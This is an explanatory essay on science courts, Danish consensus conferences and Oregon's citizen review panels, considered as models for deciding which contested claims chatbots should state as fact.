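Philosophers of science raise a version of the objection that these trials don't answer. Evidence never fully proves a claim, so scientists have to decide how much is enough to accept it, and that depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. Suppose judges think a new food dye is 95% likely to be harmless. If they are wrong, people will get cancer from a product that only improves the color of food, so the judges may want far more than 95% certainty before they call it harmless. They might accept much worse odds for a drug given to patients who would otherwise die. In both cases, the judges' finding reads as a plain fact but depends on their decision about how much risk is acceptable.

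One reply is that the judges should state how confident they are, say 95%, and let somebody else decide whether that is enough. Martin similarly says that any such procedure should label its uncertainty and, where possible, put a number on it. This helps a good deal, but the judges still have to decide how carefully to check the evidence before they settle on 95% rather than 80%. Martin also points out that value judgements can enter much earlier, when scientists build a mathematical model and have to assume numbers for quantities nobody knows. He wants them to identify each assumption and explain how it affects the answer.

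A chatbot that states a claim as fact doesn't give the claim's probability, so someone has to decide how probable a claim must be before the chatbot may state it that way. The right threshold depends on what the user will do with the answer, which the model often has no information about. A science court could supply the probabilities, but setting the threshold is a choice about risk, and scientists have no special right to make it.

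### Do adversaries make things worse?

Critics feared that scientists acting as advocates would behave like lawyers, who are supposed to win. The law professor Abraham Sofaer called adversarial hearings "peculiarly ill-suited" to finding the truth, because they are designed to be fair to the parties. They can also be slow. Field recalls a US government hearing, with cross-examination, on whether peanut butter should contain 87.5% or 90% peanuts. It lasted more than ten years and produced over 7,700 pages of transcript.

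Martin, a law professor, thought the critics had overlooked that cross-examination forces opponents to answer each other's arguments, which they can avoid doing in scholarly articles. He also thought a firm referee could prevent most of the bullying and theatre. The Syracuse trial partly supports him, since both sides became more precise and some of their differences disappeared. But the scientists exchanged lists by post through Mazur, with no audience or judges to impress. The evidence is therefore stronger for making opponents read each other's claims than for making them argue in a hearing room.

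### Who chooses the question?

The physicist Barry Casper argued that choosing which questions matter is a political act. A science court in Minnesota, for example, would probably have examined whether the power line endangered people's health. But Casper and the political scientist Paul Wellstone interviewed farmers involved in the protest and concluded that health and safety had not been their main reasons for opposing the line. Casper was not neutral, as he later ran for lieutenant governor on the farmers' side. If he was right, though, the court could have produced an excellent report on electromagnetic fields without resolving most of the dispute.

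The task force's procedure reduces the problem because each side writes its own list of relevant facts, so neither can exclude an inconvenient one. But the procedure doesn't constrain whoever picks the topic and the date. Even if every hearing were fair, an AI company could send the court only the disputes in which it expected a favorable verdict.

Critics also worried that people would treat the court's findings as final, and brought up Galileo's trial and Orwell's *1984*. *Can a Science Court Settle Controversies Between Scientists?* (Garfield, 1989) reprints an earlier essay arguing that a court with great authority might cut public debate short, while one with little would be another advisory panel that the losers ignore. Chatbots make the risk of cutting debate short more serious, because few people would read a science court's report, but millions might hear its conclusions from a model,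 possibly without the qualifications.

### Three redesigns

Martin (1977), in *The Proposed "Science Court"*, defended Kantrowitz's model as the best available, suggested refinements and worked through an imaginary case. Two years later, he thought the full court was too elaborate for all but a few questions of national importance. He wanted existing agencies to adopt its methods in whatever form was practical, as long as opponents had to address each other's arguments, uncertainty was labelled and the person in charge was impartial. This approach is more realistic for AI, because there are far too many contested claims to hold a public hearing on each. A company could require a written exchange between opposing experts for most claims and hold hearings for a few.

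Jurs instead proposed a real federal court for lawsuits that turn on difficult science. Its judges would have scientific training and permanent posts, and other judges could overturn their decisions on appeal. The court would keep juries, because the US Constitution guarantees them in many civil cases. In their written opinions, the judges would separate agreed facts, contested facts, conclusions and gaps in the evidence, much as the 1976 task force had wanted.

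In a lawsuit, the parties and the question are already fixed, which removes much of the argument about who chooses them. A lawsuit would also avoid the problem that ended the Minnesota attempt, since a company can't simply decline to be sued. The drawback for AI is that courts only hear disputes in which somebody claims a legal injury. A patient can sue a drug company over a side effect, but it is hard to think who would sue whom over the origin of SARS-CoV-2 in a way that gave a US court access to the evidence.

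The political scientist Zeynep Pamuk would have a jury of randomly chosen citizens make the decision. In Undark's *Zeynep Pamuk on the Case for Creating Science Courts*, she calls Kantrowitz's version "fairly elitist" and rejects his strict separation of facts and values. In her court, scientists would defend two sides of a policy question, such as whether to have a strict or a looser Covid lockdown, and question each other in public. The jury would then pick one of the two policies.

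Pamuk thinks open disagreement can protect trust in science. Early in the pandemic, US health officials unanimously told the public not to wear masks, although scientists were debating the evidence among themselves. When the officials reversed their advice in April 2020, many people did not believe them. Pamuk accepts that a jury would need to understand some science. Researchers have separately studied how well lay panels cope with technical evidence.

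Her design deals with the fact-value objection by giving the value judgements to people with a better claim to make them. But it produces the wrong kind of verdict for a factual baseline. A jury that chooses the looser lockdown may have done so because its members believed that strict lockdowns save few lives, or because they believed that strict lockdowns save many lives but are still not worth it. The vote therefore doesn't show how a model should answer when asked how many lives lockdowns save. To settle that, the jury would have to answer the factual questions separately, which brings back the separation that Pamuk wanted to avoid.

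### Survey experiments on a "new science court"

In *Redesigning the Science Court*, Sevier (2014) ran a series of online experiments to test whether American adults would accept a science court for lawsuits. In most of them, participants read about a patient who sued a drug company after its blood pressure pills made her ill, and about the rules for hearing scientific evidence in her case. They then rated the rules from 1 to 7 on accuracy, such as how likely the court was to uncover the true facts, and on what Sevier calls legitimacy, such as whether the rules gave people a chance to make their points.

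Sevier first compared two systems. In one, each side hired its own expert and could cross-examine the other's. In the other, the court appointed a single expert whom nobody could cross-examine. Among 142 participants given a drug case, those who read about hired experts rated that system higher on legitimacy (4.77) than on accuracy (4.23), while those who read about the court's expert rated that system higher on accuracy (5.09) than on legitimacy (3.82). Sevier found the same pattern among 55 people who read about a criminal case involving a dog bite. Another 241 people, who read about the drug case, also thought the court's expert more accurate and the hired experts more legitimate.

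So Sevier combined the two. In his new science court, a judge who understands science appoints an independent expert, both sides may cross-examine that expert, and a jury decides. He compared it with three other systems in a sample of 280 people, each of whom read about one of the four. The sample probably includes the 142 people from his first experiment, because the ratings for two of the systems are almost identical. These were the averages:

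| System | Preference | Accuracy | Legitimacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| New science court | 6.05 | 5.64 | 5.24 |
| Each side hires its own expert | 4.04 | 4.23 | 4.78 |
| Each side hires an expert from the court's list | 4.31 | 4.32 | 4.75 |
| Court's expert, no cross-examination | 5.02 | 5.09 | 3.82 |

The new court did best on every measure. Its lead on legitimacy over the two systems with hired experts was fairly small, but larger than would be likely by chance. A statistical analysis suggested that people preferred the new court partly because they thought it was more accurate and more legitimate.

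These ratings measure what people expect of a court after a few minutes' reading. Nobody checked whether any of the systems gets the science right. The ratings also don't measure legitimacy in the sense of a right to have a verdict accepted. The experiment tested less than Sevier's label suggests, too. The version participants read about differed from the others mainly in having an independent expert who could be cross-examined, so the results provide little evidence about scientist judges, who were central to Kantrowitz's plan.

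These results may not apply to AI. Sevier asked people to imagine themselves as potential litigants, and they valued being heard. Someone who asks a chatbot about vaccines has no case before the court and no lawyer to speak for them. They might still prefer a verdict that experts reached after open questioning, but no one has tested that.

### The minimum wage in a science court

Suppose several AI companies pay an independent foundation to hold a hearing on the claim that a moderate rise in the minimum wage eliminates few jobs. The advocates would first have to rewrite the claim, because "moderate" and "few" are too vague to test. One side might propose that where the minimum wage stays below half the typical local wage, raising it by 10% reduces the number of jobs held by teenagers by less than 1% within two years. The other side might object that employers can cut hours instead of jobs,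 or take longer than two years to buy machines that replace workers. After a few rounds, the advocates would have split the claim into perhaps a dozen narrower ones.

The two sides would probably agree on some claims about the minimum wage. Few economists would deny that a minimum far above what most local workers earn would cost jobs. The hearing would then be about moderate rises, and mostly about what would have happened without them. One advocate might rely on studies that compare neighbouring counties across a state border, where only one state raised its minimum. The opponent could ask whether the comparison is fair when workers and customers can cross the border.

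The judges could be statisticians, epidemiologists and economists who work on other subjects. They would understand the problem of finding a fair comparison and would have no published position on the minimum wage to defend. They might uphold the statement about small rises, reject it, or find that the studies are inconclusive. Mazur's experience suggests that the last outcome would be common for the claims at the centre of the dispute.

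Even then, a chatbot could tell users more than "economists disagree". It could explain how large an increase has to be before economists disagree about its effects, and which groups of workers they disagree about. It should also give the judges' figures instead of calling the losses "few", because whether a loss of 1% of teenage jobs counts as few depends partly on how much one values the higher pay of everyone else. Somebody would also have to reopen the case when important new studies appeared, or the model would keep repeating an old verdict.

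The court could not rule on "Nuclear power is safe." Mazur wrote in 1973 that scientist judges might decide how many cancers a given amount of radiation would cause, but had no special wisdom about how many cancers to accept in return for electricity. So the advocates would have to replace the claim with factual claims about, for example, how many people each source of electricity has killed per unit produced, or how likely a serious accident is at a particular type of reactor.

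Some of those would be hard to separate from policy. Very low doses of radiation cause too few cancers, if any, for researchers to count, so estimates of deaths from an accident depend on an assumption about how the risk falls with the dose. An accident that exposes millions of people to a little radiation may eventually kill thousands if the risk falls in proportion to the dose, but very few if doses below some level do no harm. The judges could publish both totals and the assumption behind each. A chatbot that repeated only one total would be favoring one assumption.

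## What did the Danish consensus conferences do, and could one settle a fact?

Denmark's consensus conferences gave laypeople the judging role that scientists have in a science court. From 1987, the Danish Board of Technology, a public body that advised parliament, ran conferences in which ordinary citizens questioned the experts. The format was used much more than the science court. By the end of 1999, the Board had held 18 conferences and organisers in other countries had held at least 19, according to Marris and Joly's *Between Consensus and Citizens* (1999).

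### The medical conferences

Denmark already had another kind of consensus conference, which is easy to confuse with the Board's. In 1983 the Danish Medical Research Council borrowed a format from the US National Institutes of Health for assessing medical technologies. Jorgensen's *Profile of the Consensus Development Program in Denmark* describes how it worked. A panel of doctors, academics, journalists, politicians and patient representatives heard about 15 expert papers on the first day. The panel questioned the experts the next morning, then spent the rest of the day and the night writing a statement. On the third morning the experts could point out factual errors, but only the panel decided the conclusions.

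The first subject was the early detection of breast cancer, which Kantrowitz had claimed as a success for the science court. The panel found no evidence that X-ray screening of all women worked, so it did not recommend it. The experts who had presented the papers thought the opposite and were unhappy with the result. Denmark did not introduce general screening at the time, while Sweden did. Jorgensen believes the conferences had some influence on health policy but concedes that nobody had formally evaluated them. Denmark has since introduced national screening, and researchers still disagree about how many lives it saves, so it is still hard to say whether the panel was right.

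The 1983 panel came closer to ruling on a question of fact, whether screening reduces deaths, than the Board's lay panels usually did. But it included doctors and academics, who could read a clinical trial for themselves. The Board replaced them with ordinary citizens and added two weekends of preparation.

### From invitation to report

The Board first appointed a planning committee of about six to eight specialists in different aspects of the subject. The committee had to keep the project balanced between disciplines (Blok 2007, *Experts on public trial*). It approved the panel's introductory reading, which a science journalist often wrote, and drew up a list of experts who could appear.

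The Board then recruited the panel, usually 12 to 16 people from a mix of social backgrounds, and tried to exclude "hidden experts" among the applicants. A group this small can't be statistically representative of a country. The 1995 panel on gene therapy had only 11 members, according to Participedia, an online catalogue of public participation projects.

The members spent two weekends learning about the subject. By the end of the second, they had written their questions and chosen experts from the committee's list to answer them. This gave them more control than a jury, which hears whatever witnesses the lawyers call. But they could not easily request experts they had never heard of, or raise questions they did not know enough to think of.

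At the conference, the experts answered the panel's questions for about two days in front of journalists and interested groups. The panel then withdrew for roughly 24 hours to write its report. *The Danish Consensus Conference* (2026) describes the members as working towards a shared understanding through discussion, without a majority decision or a negotiated deal. The Board sent the finished report to parliament and the press. The process normally took about a year to organise.

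### Gene technology, 1987

The first lay conference covered gene technology in industry and agriculture, and the Board timed it to coincide with a debate in parliament. The panel wrote about both risks and ethics. Parliament accepted one of the panel's main recommendations and excluded animals from the national research programme on gene technology for 1987 to 1990 (Levidow 2007, *Contesting Lay/Expert Boundaries*).

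Parliament was already sympathetic to the panel's view, though, and might have left animals out of the programme anyway. Its "green" majority had passed a law in 1986 prohibiting the release of genetically modified organisms unless enough was known about their ecological effects. Environmental groups had also been campaigning on the subject for several years, partly with public money. Levidow thinks the conference mattered more through the wider debate that followed, when the Board and an adult education association supported more than 500 local meetings across the country.

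### Gene therapy, 1995

The Danish Board of Technology wanted lay people to assess gene therapy, which treats disease by putting genetic material into a patient's cells, and to consider whether Denmark should allow it at all. The introduction to the Board's *Consensus Conference on Gene Therapy* (1995) lists factual questions raised by the therapy, such as whether future generations could inherit the changes, and ethical ones, such as how repairs to the body might alter the way people think about themselves and about illness.

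During the conference, experts told the panel that patents could not cover medical treatments, citing Danish practice. This was correct but incomplete. Danish law, like the European Patent Convention, excluded methods of treating patients but allowed patents on products used in treatment, such as a drug or a modified virus that carries a gene into cells. American law allowed patents on both. In March 1995, six months before the conference, the US patent office had granted a broad patent on a form of gene therapy in which doctors alter a patient's cells outside the body and then return them.

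A panel member worried about the price of gene therapy could easily have concluded from the experts' answer that no company would be able to monopolise it. Evans and colleagues would call this a failure of broad truthfulness, because a true statement left a false impression. Laypeople had little chance of noticing the omission. In a science court, an opposing advocate would have had a reason to look up the American patent and ask about it. A consensus conference relies on another expert to know about the omission and bother to correct it.

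### Environmental economics, 2003

Most conferences examined a technology, but the one in May 2003 examined a profession, environmental economics. Environmental economists put a price on things such as clean water, partly by asking people what they would pay for them, so that governments can compare the costs and benefits of a policy. The Danish government had promised "more environment for money" and had put the statistician Bjørn Lomborg, a well-known critic of environmentalists, in charge of a new institute that relied largely on this kind of analysis. Many people suspected the government wanted it as an excuse for spending cuts.

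The panel heard 19 experts, nine of them economists. One of the main disputes was over the discount rate, the percentage by which economists reduce the value of a future cost or benefit for each year until it arrives. At a rate of 3%, environmental damage worth 1 million kroner a century from now counts as about 52,000 kroner today. At 1%, it counts as about 370,000. The choice of rate can decide whether a policy looks worthwhile, and the choice depends partly on how much one cares about people not yet born.

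The economists discussed the rate as a technical matter. An environmental sociologist then proposed setting it at zero, which would undo much of their method, and the economists' replies showed how much they disagreed. The panel wrote in its report that environmental economists "seem to disagree amongst themselves" about the rate. It accepted the method as useful under certain conditions, including that economists state their uncertainties publicly and leave the ethical decisions to politicians.

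Blok attended the conference, read its documents and interviewed the Board's project coordinator. He argues that the economists did badly because they would not acknowledge the value judgements in their own work. The coordinator said panel members "lost some respect" for the economists because they seemed unable to listen. Some economists complained afterwards that the citizens would not listen to them.

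The panel found a real disagreement that the economists had tended to play down. It also included some of the sociologist's points in its report almost word for word. She may well have been right, and she knew the economists' survey methods from her own work. But Blok accepts that laypeople have to judge experts partly by their manner, their employer and how well they speak, because they cannot check most of what the experts say. Judging experts this way would also help a persuasive expert who was wrong.

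### What the conferences changed

In *Nations at ease with radical knowledge*, Horst and Irwin (2010) found it very hard to identify recommendations from Danish consensus conferences that had gone directly into public policy. They quote and disagree with the sociologist Anthony Giddens, who wrote that the conferences had "directly influenced parliamentary decisions".

A few conferences, mostly early ones, may have influenced parliament. Besides the 1987 vote on animals, parliament decided against irradiating food, except for dry spices, after a 1989 conference on the subject. Jorgensen says another conference, held on water pollution at the prime minister's request, had an immediate effect on parliament's decision. In these cases politicians were already about to decide something, and at least one of them had asked for advice. In 2003 the government had already committed itself to environmental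 economics, and the parliamentary group on environmental policy did not discuss the panel's report. The coordinator told Blok that this was unusual and disappointing.

Joss (1998), in *Danish consensus conferences as a model of participatory technology assessment*, surveyed and interviewed members of the Danish parliament. He concluded that public participation should help parliament decide rather than replace its decision. An AI company would probably want a panel to do more than advise, because if the company merely took the panel's report into account, it would still be choosing what its model states as fact.

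Horst and Irwin think that counting changes in the law misses much of the point. They connect the conferences to a Danish tradition, associated with the nineteenth-century priest and politician N.F.S. Grundtvig, in which ordinary people who talk things over are thought to understand the common good better than the learned do. A Danish panel could draw on this tradition when it claimed to speak for the country. A chatbot's users live all over the world and share no such tradition, so a panel that spoke for them would need another source of legitimacy.

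### The format abroad

Britain held its first national consensus conference in London in November 1994, on plant biotechnology. According to the Open University's *Consensus conferences*, the 16 panel members ranged from an airline pilot to a road sweeper. The procedure was close to the Danish one, but the political setting was very different. The Danish panel of 1987 reported to a parliament that was about to vote. Staff at the Science Museum proposed the British conference, and a public research council for biotechnology paid for it. Levidow reports that the council hesitated until the organisers chose genetically modified crops, which seemed the "least contentious" part of the field. Civil servants objected that nobody was debating policy on these crops at the time.

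France made the opposite mistake. In November 1997 its government announced a consensus conference on genetically modified organisms and, in the same press release, its decision to let farmers grow a modified maize. Environmental groups called the conference an attempt to win acceptance for a decision the government had already made. Marris and Joly add that the organisers had only six months, about half the usual time, and held the event during the football World Cup, which France was hosting.

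In *Democracy at its best?* (2007), Nielsen, Lassen and Sandøe compared conferences on genetically modified organisms in Denmark, Norway and France. They argue that people in the three countries had different ideas of what the conferences were for and how much a layperson's knowledge should count. This makes it risky to copy the procedure and expect the Danish results, particularly for a body meant to serve many countries.

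### Could a panel settle a fact?

The Board's panels mostly considered whether a technology was acceptable and how the state should control it. They needed facts for this, but settling them was not their main task. In March 1999, for instance, a 14-member panel on genetically modified food recommended strict regulation without a complete ban. Participedia's summary also includes something closer to a factual finding, that these foods offered few or no direct advantages at the time but might offer some later. Even that depends on what counts as an advantage and for whom.

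Each conference had factual questions inside the larger one:

| Conference | Main question | A factual question inside it |
|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer, 1983 (medical panel) | Should Denmark screen all women? | Does screening reduce deaths? |
| Gene therapy, 1995 | Should Denmark allow it? | Can a patient's children inherit the changes? |
| Genetically modified food, 1999 | How should Denmark regulate it? | Does it offer consumers any benefit? |
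| Environmental economics, 2003 | How should politicians use it? | How uncertain are its estimates? |

A conference could take a question from the last column as its main topic, but past conferences offer little evidence that it would answer correctly. Evaluators have mostly studied the procedure and its influence on policy. To measure accuracy, someone would have to compare the factual statements in the old reports with what researchers know now. This would be cheap, and an AI company seriously considering the format should pay for it first.

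In a conference on vaccines and autism, much would depend on which experts the planning committee chose. A list that reflected opinion among researchers might include nobody who believed in a link. If the list instead reflected the political dispute in the United States, half of the experts might believe in one, and the panel of 14 laypeople would reasonably report that experts disagree. The committee would have to decide how settled the question was before the panel met to consider it. Blok wants organisers to choose experts with varied views and backgrounds, which is good advice for a conference on environmental economics but could produce false balance on vaccines.

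On the minimum wage, the panel would probably notice that economists disagree, just as the 2003 panel noticed their disagreement over the discount rate, but a chatbot can already tell users that. Deciding whose studies are better is harder, and two weekends is not long to learn how to compare employment in neighbouring counties. A panel on the origin of SARS-CoV-2 would be missing the same evidence from China as everyone else.

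Nuclear power suits the format best. A consensus conference could take scientists' estimates of accident risk and consider whether people should accept that risk in return for electricity. Its answer would be the judgement of a dozen or so people and would not establish as fact that nuclear power is safe, so a chatbot should attribute it to them.

One precaution would be to run several conferences on the same claim, each with its own planners and experts. Something like this happened by chance in 1999, when Denmark, Canada and Australia held conferences on food biotechnology in the same month. *Publics at the technology table* (Einsiedel, Jelsøe and Breck, 2001) compares the three. If the panels reached the same factual finding, it would be less likely to depend on one good speaker. They could all be wrong, though, if the experts in every country shared a mistake.

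Organisers might also try to keep values out altogether, as a German project of 1991–92 on crops that tolerate weedkiller came close to doing. Its 50 or so participants included supporters and opponents of the crops, regulators, and farming and consumer groups, so it was not a lay conference. The organisers limited the discussion mainly to evidence about the crops' possible consequences and turned down the environmental groups' request to compare the crops with other ways of controlling weeds. The groups left before the end, partly because of the long expert reports they had to comment on. One of their experts said he had not imagined that "you could destroy participation by throwing paper on top of people". In Levidow's account, the organisers wanted to know whether the crops were dangerous, but the groups also wanted to discuss whether farming needed them. Casper's complaint about the Minnesota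 power line was similar.

### The duty to agree

Critics of the format say requiring participants to agree hides dissent. Levidow warns that a search for consensus can narrow the problems people discuss and suppress competing accounts of them. Ulrike Felt and Brian Wynne, whom Horst and Irwin quote, ask why policymakers should find a consensus more useful than a description of where people disagree. The political theorist Chantal Mouffe goes further and regards conflict as unavoidable in democratic politics.

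Suppose ten members of a panel think small rises in the minimum wage eliminate few jobs, and four think the studies are too weak to tell. They might agree to write that the losses are "probably modest, though uncertain". A reader could not tell from this that the panel had split ten to four, or whether the four agreed to the wording because they had changed their minds or because they were tired. Blok points out that no records of the Danish panel's private discussions exist, and that researchers could not sit in on them.

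Defenders reply that requiring members to agree improves the discussion. A majority that only has to win a vote can ignore the minority's arguments, but one that needs everyone's consent has to answer them. The political scientist Patrick Hamlett, whose case Levidow summarises and then criticises, adds that people who must give reasons in public tend to appeal to common interests and may revise the preferences they arrived with. An agreed report can also describe disagreement, as the 2003 panel's did, although that disagreement was among the experts, not the panel members.

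This is a good defence when the panel is choosing a policy. If some members want a ban and others want no rules, strict regulation may be a sensible compromise that everyone can accept. The defence is much weaker when the panel is deciding a fact. If half the panel thinks a chemical causes 10 deaths a year and the other half thinks it causes 100, nobody believes the compromise figure of 50. A single stubborn member could also prevent any verdict.

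The simplest change would be to keep the discussion but drop the requirement to reach consensus. Members would try to agree, then vote secretly on each factual claim, and the organisers would publish the numbers with the reasons on each side. Denmark's Council of Ethics, an expert body, is a partial precedent. It was also supposed to reach consensus but often failed, and many of its recommendations described where its members disagreed. Blok would probably be comfortable with such a change, since he thinks consensus may be too ambitious a goal in the most stubborn controversies. He suggests these events are also valuable as "expert dissent conferences", because they force experts to reveal their disagreements in public.

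### How the Board lost its public status

A 1995 law made the Board an independent institution. It chose its own topics and methods, and members of parliament could not sit on its governing board. But its basic grant came from the annual state budget, and the state cut it heavily in 2001. In his New Year's speech for 2002, Prime Minister Anders Fogh Rasmussen attacked a "tyranny of experts" and promised to close some expert committees. The Board was on the list, even though it was best known for letting laypeople question experts. It survived with less money but had almost stopped holding consensus conferences by the end of the decade. When Horst and Irwin wrote, the most recent was in 2005, as part of a European project, and the Board had no plans for another.

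The Board's public funding ended under a different government. On 15 November 2011 all the parties in parliament agreed to add 300 million kroner to a research fund and to fund part of this by ending the Board's grant. The grant was 10.5 million kroner in 2011, according to the research ministry's bill to abolish the Board, *Forslag til Lov om ophævelse af lov om Teknologirådet* (2012), so it covered less than 4% of the increase. In its reply to the draft bill, *Høringssvar vedr. udkast til lovforslag* (2011), the Board argued that public money had allowed it to start projects without pressure from anyone with an interest in the result. It asked for an international evaluation before parliament decided.

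The Danish parliament, Folketinget, went ahead with the bill. In its published report, the responsible committee praised the Board's independence and impartiality but recommended the bill unchanged. There was little public protest. Horst (2014), in *On the weakness of strong ties*, suggests that the Board's success may have been part of the reason, because it had become such an established institution that the public gave it little active support.

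The Board's work continued in a private foundation, which merged with another organisation in 2023 and took the name Democracy X in 2024, according to the *Denmark* page of EPTA, the European network of bodies that assess technology for parliaments. Holm, Neuhaus and Bitsch (2025) put its size at about 50 specialists, so the expertise survived the loss of public status, but that loss changed who could start a project. In an answer published by Folketinget, the minister wrote that the foundation would have to compete for work on the same terms as anyone else, with no money reserved for it in the state budget. Such an organisation can still run a fair panel, but it depends on customers to pay for the questions it takes up. If it judged claims for chatbots, the most likely customers would be the companies whose answers were in dispute.

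## How well do randomly chosen citizens judge questions of fact?

Evaluators of the Danish conferences rarely checked whether the lay panels had their facts right. Researchers have checked this in the US state of Oregon, where panels of voters write a page of facts and arguments about ballot proposals. These panels are mini-publics, and the organisers balance the members chosen by lot to roughly resemble the population.

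### What mini-publics produce

Mini-publics differ most in what they deliver at the end.

In a deliberative poll, the organisers survey a sample of people, give them information and time to discuss it, and then ask the same questions again. *Using a Deliberative Poll on breast cancer screening* describes a Danish project on screening, which was also the subject of the 1983 medical conference. People answered questions when they signed up, after an information video, after the discussion and a month later. Between 85 and 89 people answered. The researchers looked at whether each person's opinions were stable over time and consistent with one another, which are reasonable signs of careful thought. But a stable, consistent opinion can still rest on a false belief about how many lives screening saves.

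A citizens' assembly delivers recommendations and is usually larger, with perhaps 100 to 150 members who meet over several weekends. Ireland has held assemblies on same-sex marriage and abortion (Kyi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026, *From Clicks to Consensus*), and France held one on climate policy. The French organisers asked how to cut emissions fairly, so the members could assume that emissions warm the planet. In a survey described in *"Co-construction" in deliberative democracy*, more than 65% of respondents backed every measure that the assembly wanted to put to a referendum. This support is useful to a politician, but it is not evidence that the measures would work.

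Oregon's Citizens' Initiative Review produces a page for voters that includes a list of key findings. It is the closest precedent for a panel that would decide what chatbots state as fact, because its members choose which factual claims are reliable enough to send to every voter.

### The Oregon procedure

Oregonians can propose a law and put it to a statewide vote by collecting enough signatures. Campaigners on both sides then advertise heavily, and voters often know little else about the proposal. The state tried out citizen panels in 2010 and set up a permanent commission to run them in 2011.

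Ballotpedia's *Oregon Citizens' Initiative Review Commission* describes how the commission runs a review. The commission chooses a measure, taking into account its cost, whether it would change the state constitution and whether there is money for a review. It then recruits 18 to 24 voters and pays them a day rate based on the average wage. The panel meets for three to five days in a row, with two trained moderators. Supporters and opponents of the measure get equal time, unless most of the panel decides otherwise.

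The members question the advocates and, in some years, independent experts. They then write their key findings and the best arguments on each side, in at most 250 words per part. State law (*ORS 250.141 Citizen panel statements*) requires the findings to be impartial and lets the panel print how many members agreed with each. Advocates from both sides read the drafts and comment, but the panel decides whether to change anything. The state prints the result in the pamphlet it mails to every registered voter, with a notice that the views in it are not the state's official views.

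Most of the evidence is several years old. The commission depends on donations, and it held no statewide review in 2018 or 2020 because it lacked money, according to the Legislative Policy and Research Office's *Direct Democracy in Oregon* (2020). In 2026 it had nothing to review because, for the first time since 1966, no citizen proposal reached the statewide ballot (News From The States, 2026). Organisers have also tried the format in Arizona, California, Colorado and Massachusetts.

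### What the panels found

The Citizens' Initiative Review (2021) has published the panels' statements. The earlier ones give the number of members who agreed with each finding:

| Subject of the measure | Finding, in short | Members who agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Prison sentences, 2010 | Mandatory minimum sentences have not proved a significant deterrent to the crimes concerned. | 21 of 24 |
| Prison sentences, 2010 | Oregon spends a larger share of its general budget on corrections than any other state. | 19 of 24 |
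| Medical marijuana, 2010 | The drug has recognised benefits for many serious conditions. | 21 of 24 |
| Private casinos, 2012 | Economists disagree on the long-term economic impact. | 22 of 24 |
| Private casinos, 2012 | The state lottery would get 25 cents of every dollar that private casinos took. | 24 of 24 |
| Corporate tax refunds, 2012 | There is no evidence that the refunds help or harm corporations. | 19 of 24 |

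The only one of these findings with unanimous support was wrong. Under the measure, casinos would have paid 25% of their revenue to the state, which would have passed 80% of that to the lottery. The lottery would therefore have received 20 cents of each dollar of casino revenue. Five members did not agree with the finding about Oregon's corrections budget, which anyone could have looked up. They may have thought it misleading rather than false. Either way, a company could not use the size of the vote to measure how certain a claim is.

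The finding that economists were divided about the impact of the casino measure is an example of a panel declaring a question open. Seven of the 24 members supported the measure, so at least five of those seven must have agreed with the finding. In 2014, a panel in Phoenix, Arizona, handled a similar problem differently. It had heard that a pension reform would cost taxpayers $350 million and that it would save them up to $500 million, so it printed both figures and attributed each to the people who had produced it. A panel on the minimum wage would probably either declare the question open or print the competing figures with their sources.

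A 2014 review in Jackson County, Oregon, provides better evidence on claims like the one about vaccines and autism. The panel considered a measure that would have banned farmers from growing genetically modified crops, and favoured it by 14 votes to 6. Yet a large majority also endorsed a finding that there is "extensive misinformation" about these crops, and that most mainstream science supports the safety of those available. Several supporters of the ban must therefore have accepted a finding that helped the other side. The panel had spent four days hearing mostly from campaigners.

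But the panel described what scientists think and did not itself state that the crops were safe. Some of its other findings read like campaign material, such as one that the ban "protects family farmers from serious risk". The vote on prison sentences is also less encouraging. The panel opposed the measure by 21 to 3, and 21 members agreed that such sentences had not proved a deterrent. If they were the same 21 people, their view of the evidence may have shaped their view of the measure, or the reverse.

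### Checking the statements

Gastil, Knobloch and Richards (2015), in *Empowering Voters through Better Information*, checked the nine statements that panels had written by 2014. They compared each assertion with the text of the measure, the evidence the panel had heard and other public information. On average, 98% of the sentences in a statement contained no factual or legal error. Five of the nine had no problems.

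The errors Gastil and colleagues found were about what the measures would do. Besides the error about the lottery's share, one panel wrongly wrote that a measure would require labels on food that was not genetically modified. In another statement, a panel claimed that a measure would let people file "frivolous" lawsuits, though Oregon law penalises them. Gastil and colleagues also objected to two sentences that were not statements of fact. In one, a panel listed among its key findings that if shops were going to sell genetically modified salmon, "we should label them".

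An average of 98% is impressive for people who had less than a week to learn the subject, but much of what they wrote can be checked against the text of a law. The score is less informative about disputed effects. In the 2010 statement on prison sentences, the majority wrote that longer mandatory sentences had "not been proven to increase public safety", while the minority wrote that statistics supported the sentences' effect on violent crime. These claims seem incompatible, yet the statement scored 100%. Both sides may have accurately reported what witnesses told them. The score is therefore better evidence that panels report testimony faithfully than that the testimony was correct.

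How well a panel is organised seems to matter. In 2014 separate panels in Oregon and Colorado met within three weeks of each other to consider the labelling of genetically modified food, and some of the same advocates appeared before both. In Oregon the moderators kept changing the agenda and the members ran short of time. Only half the members felt they had definitely learned enough to make a good decision, compared with 85% in Colorado. Oregon's statement was also the least accurate of the nine, at 91.3%, while Colorado's had no errors. These differences are large, but two panels are too few to prove much.

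That year the organisers had also shortened the reviews from five days to four and dropped most of the neutral witnesses, partly to save money. Gastil and colleagues think this made it harder for members to resolve competing claims, since neutral witnesses had often confirmed or debunked what the advocates said. The researchers prepared their evaluation for the Democracy Fund, a foundation that had an interest in a good result because it had also helped pay for the 2014 reviews, although they wrote openly about the panels' mistakes.

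### Do voters learn from the statements?

A panel's verdict is of little use if people ignore it. Gastil, Ársælsson and colleagues (2023), in *Deliberative panels as a source of public knowledge*, pooled experiments on 13 reviews held between 2010 and 2018. They surveyed 10,872 registered voters in the month before an election. Some voters read the panel's statement, while others read the official voter guide or nothing. All of them then judged whether claims about the measure were true or false. The experiments used 82 claims in total. Answers were scored from −2 for a confident mistake to +2 for a confident correct answer.

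Reading the statement raised scores by 0.18 standard deviations on average, so a typical reader did better than about 57% of the people who had not read it. Voters learned something in 12 of the 13 reviews, all except the one on prison sentences. Of the 69 claims with enough answers to analyse separately, beliefs became clearly more accurate on 33 and less accurate on three. With so many comparisons, a few will look significant by luck. After the researchers corrected for this, there were 21 improvements and no declines.

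The effect is small, but it comes from reading a single page. In the reviews where the researchers could compare the two, 50% of people who read only the panel's statement chose the right answer, compared with 44% of those who read only the state's official guide. The Democracy Fund describes an earlier experiment on the 2012 tax measure, in which voters also learned more from the panel's statement than from the same amount of paid campaign arguments.

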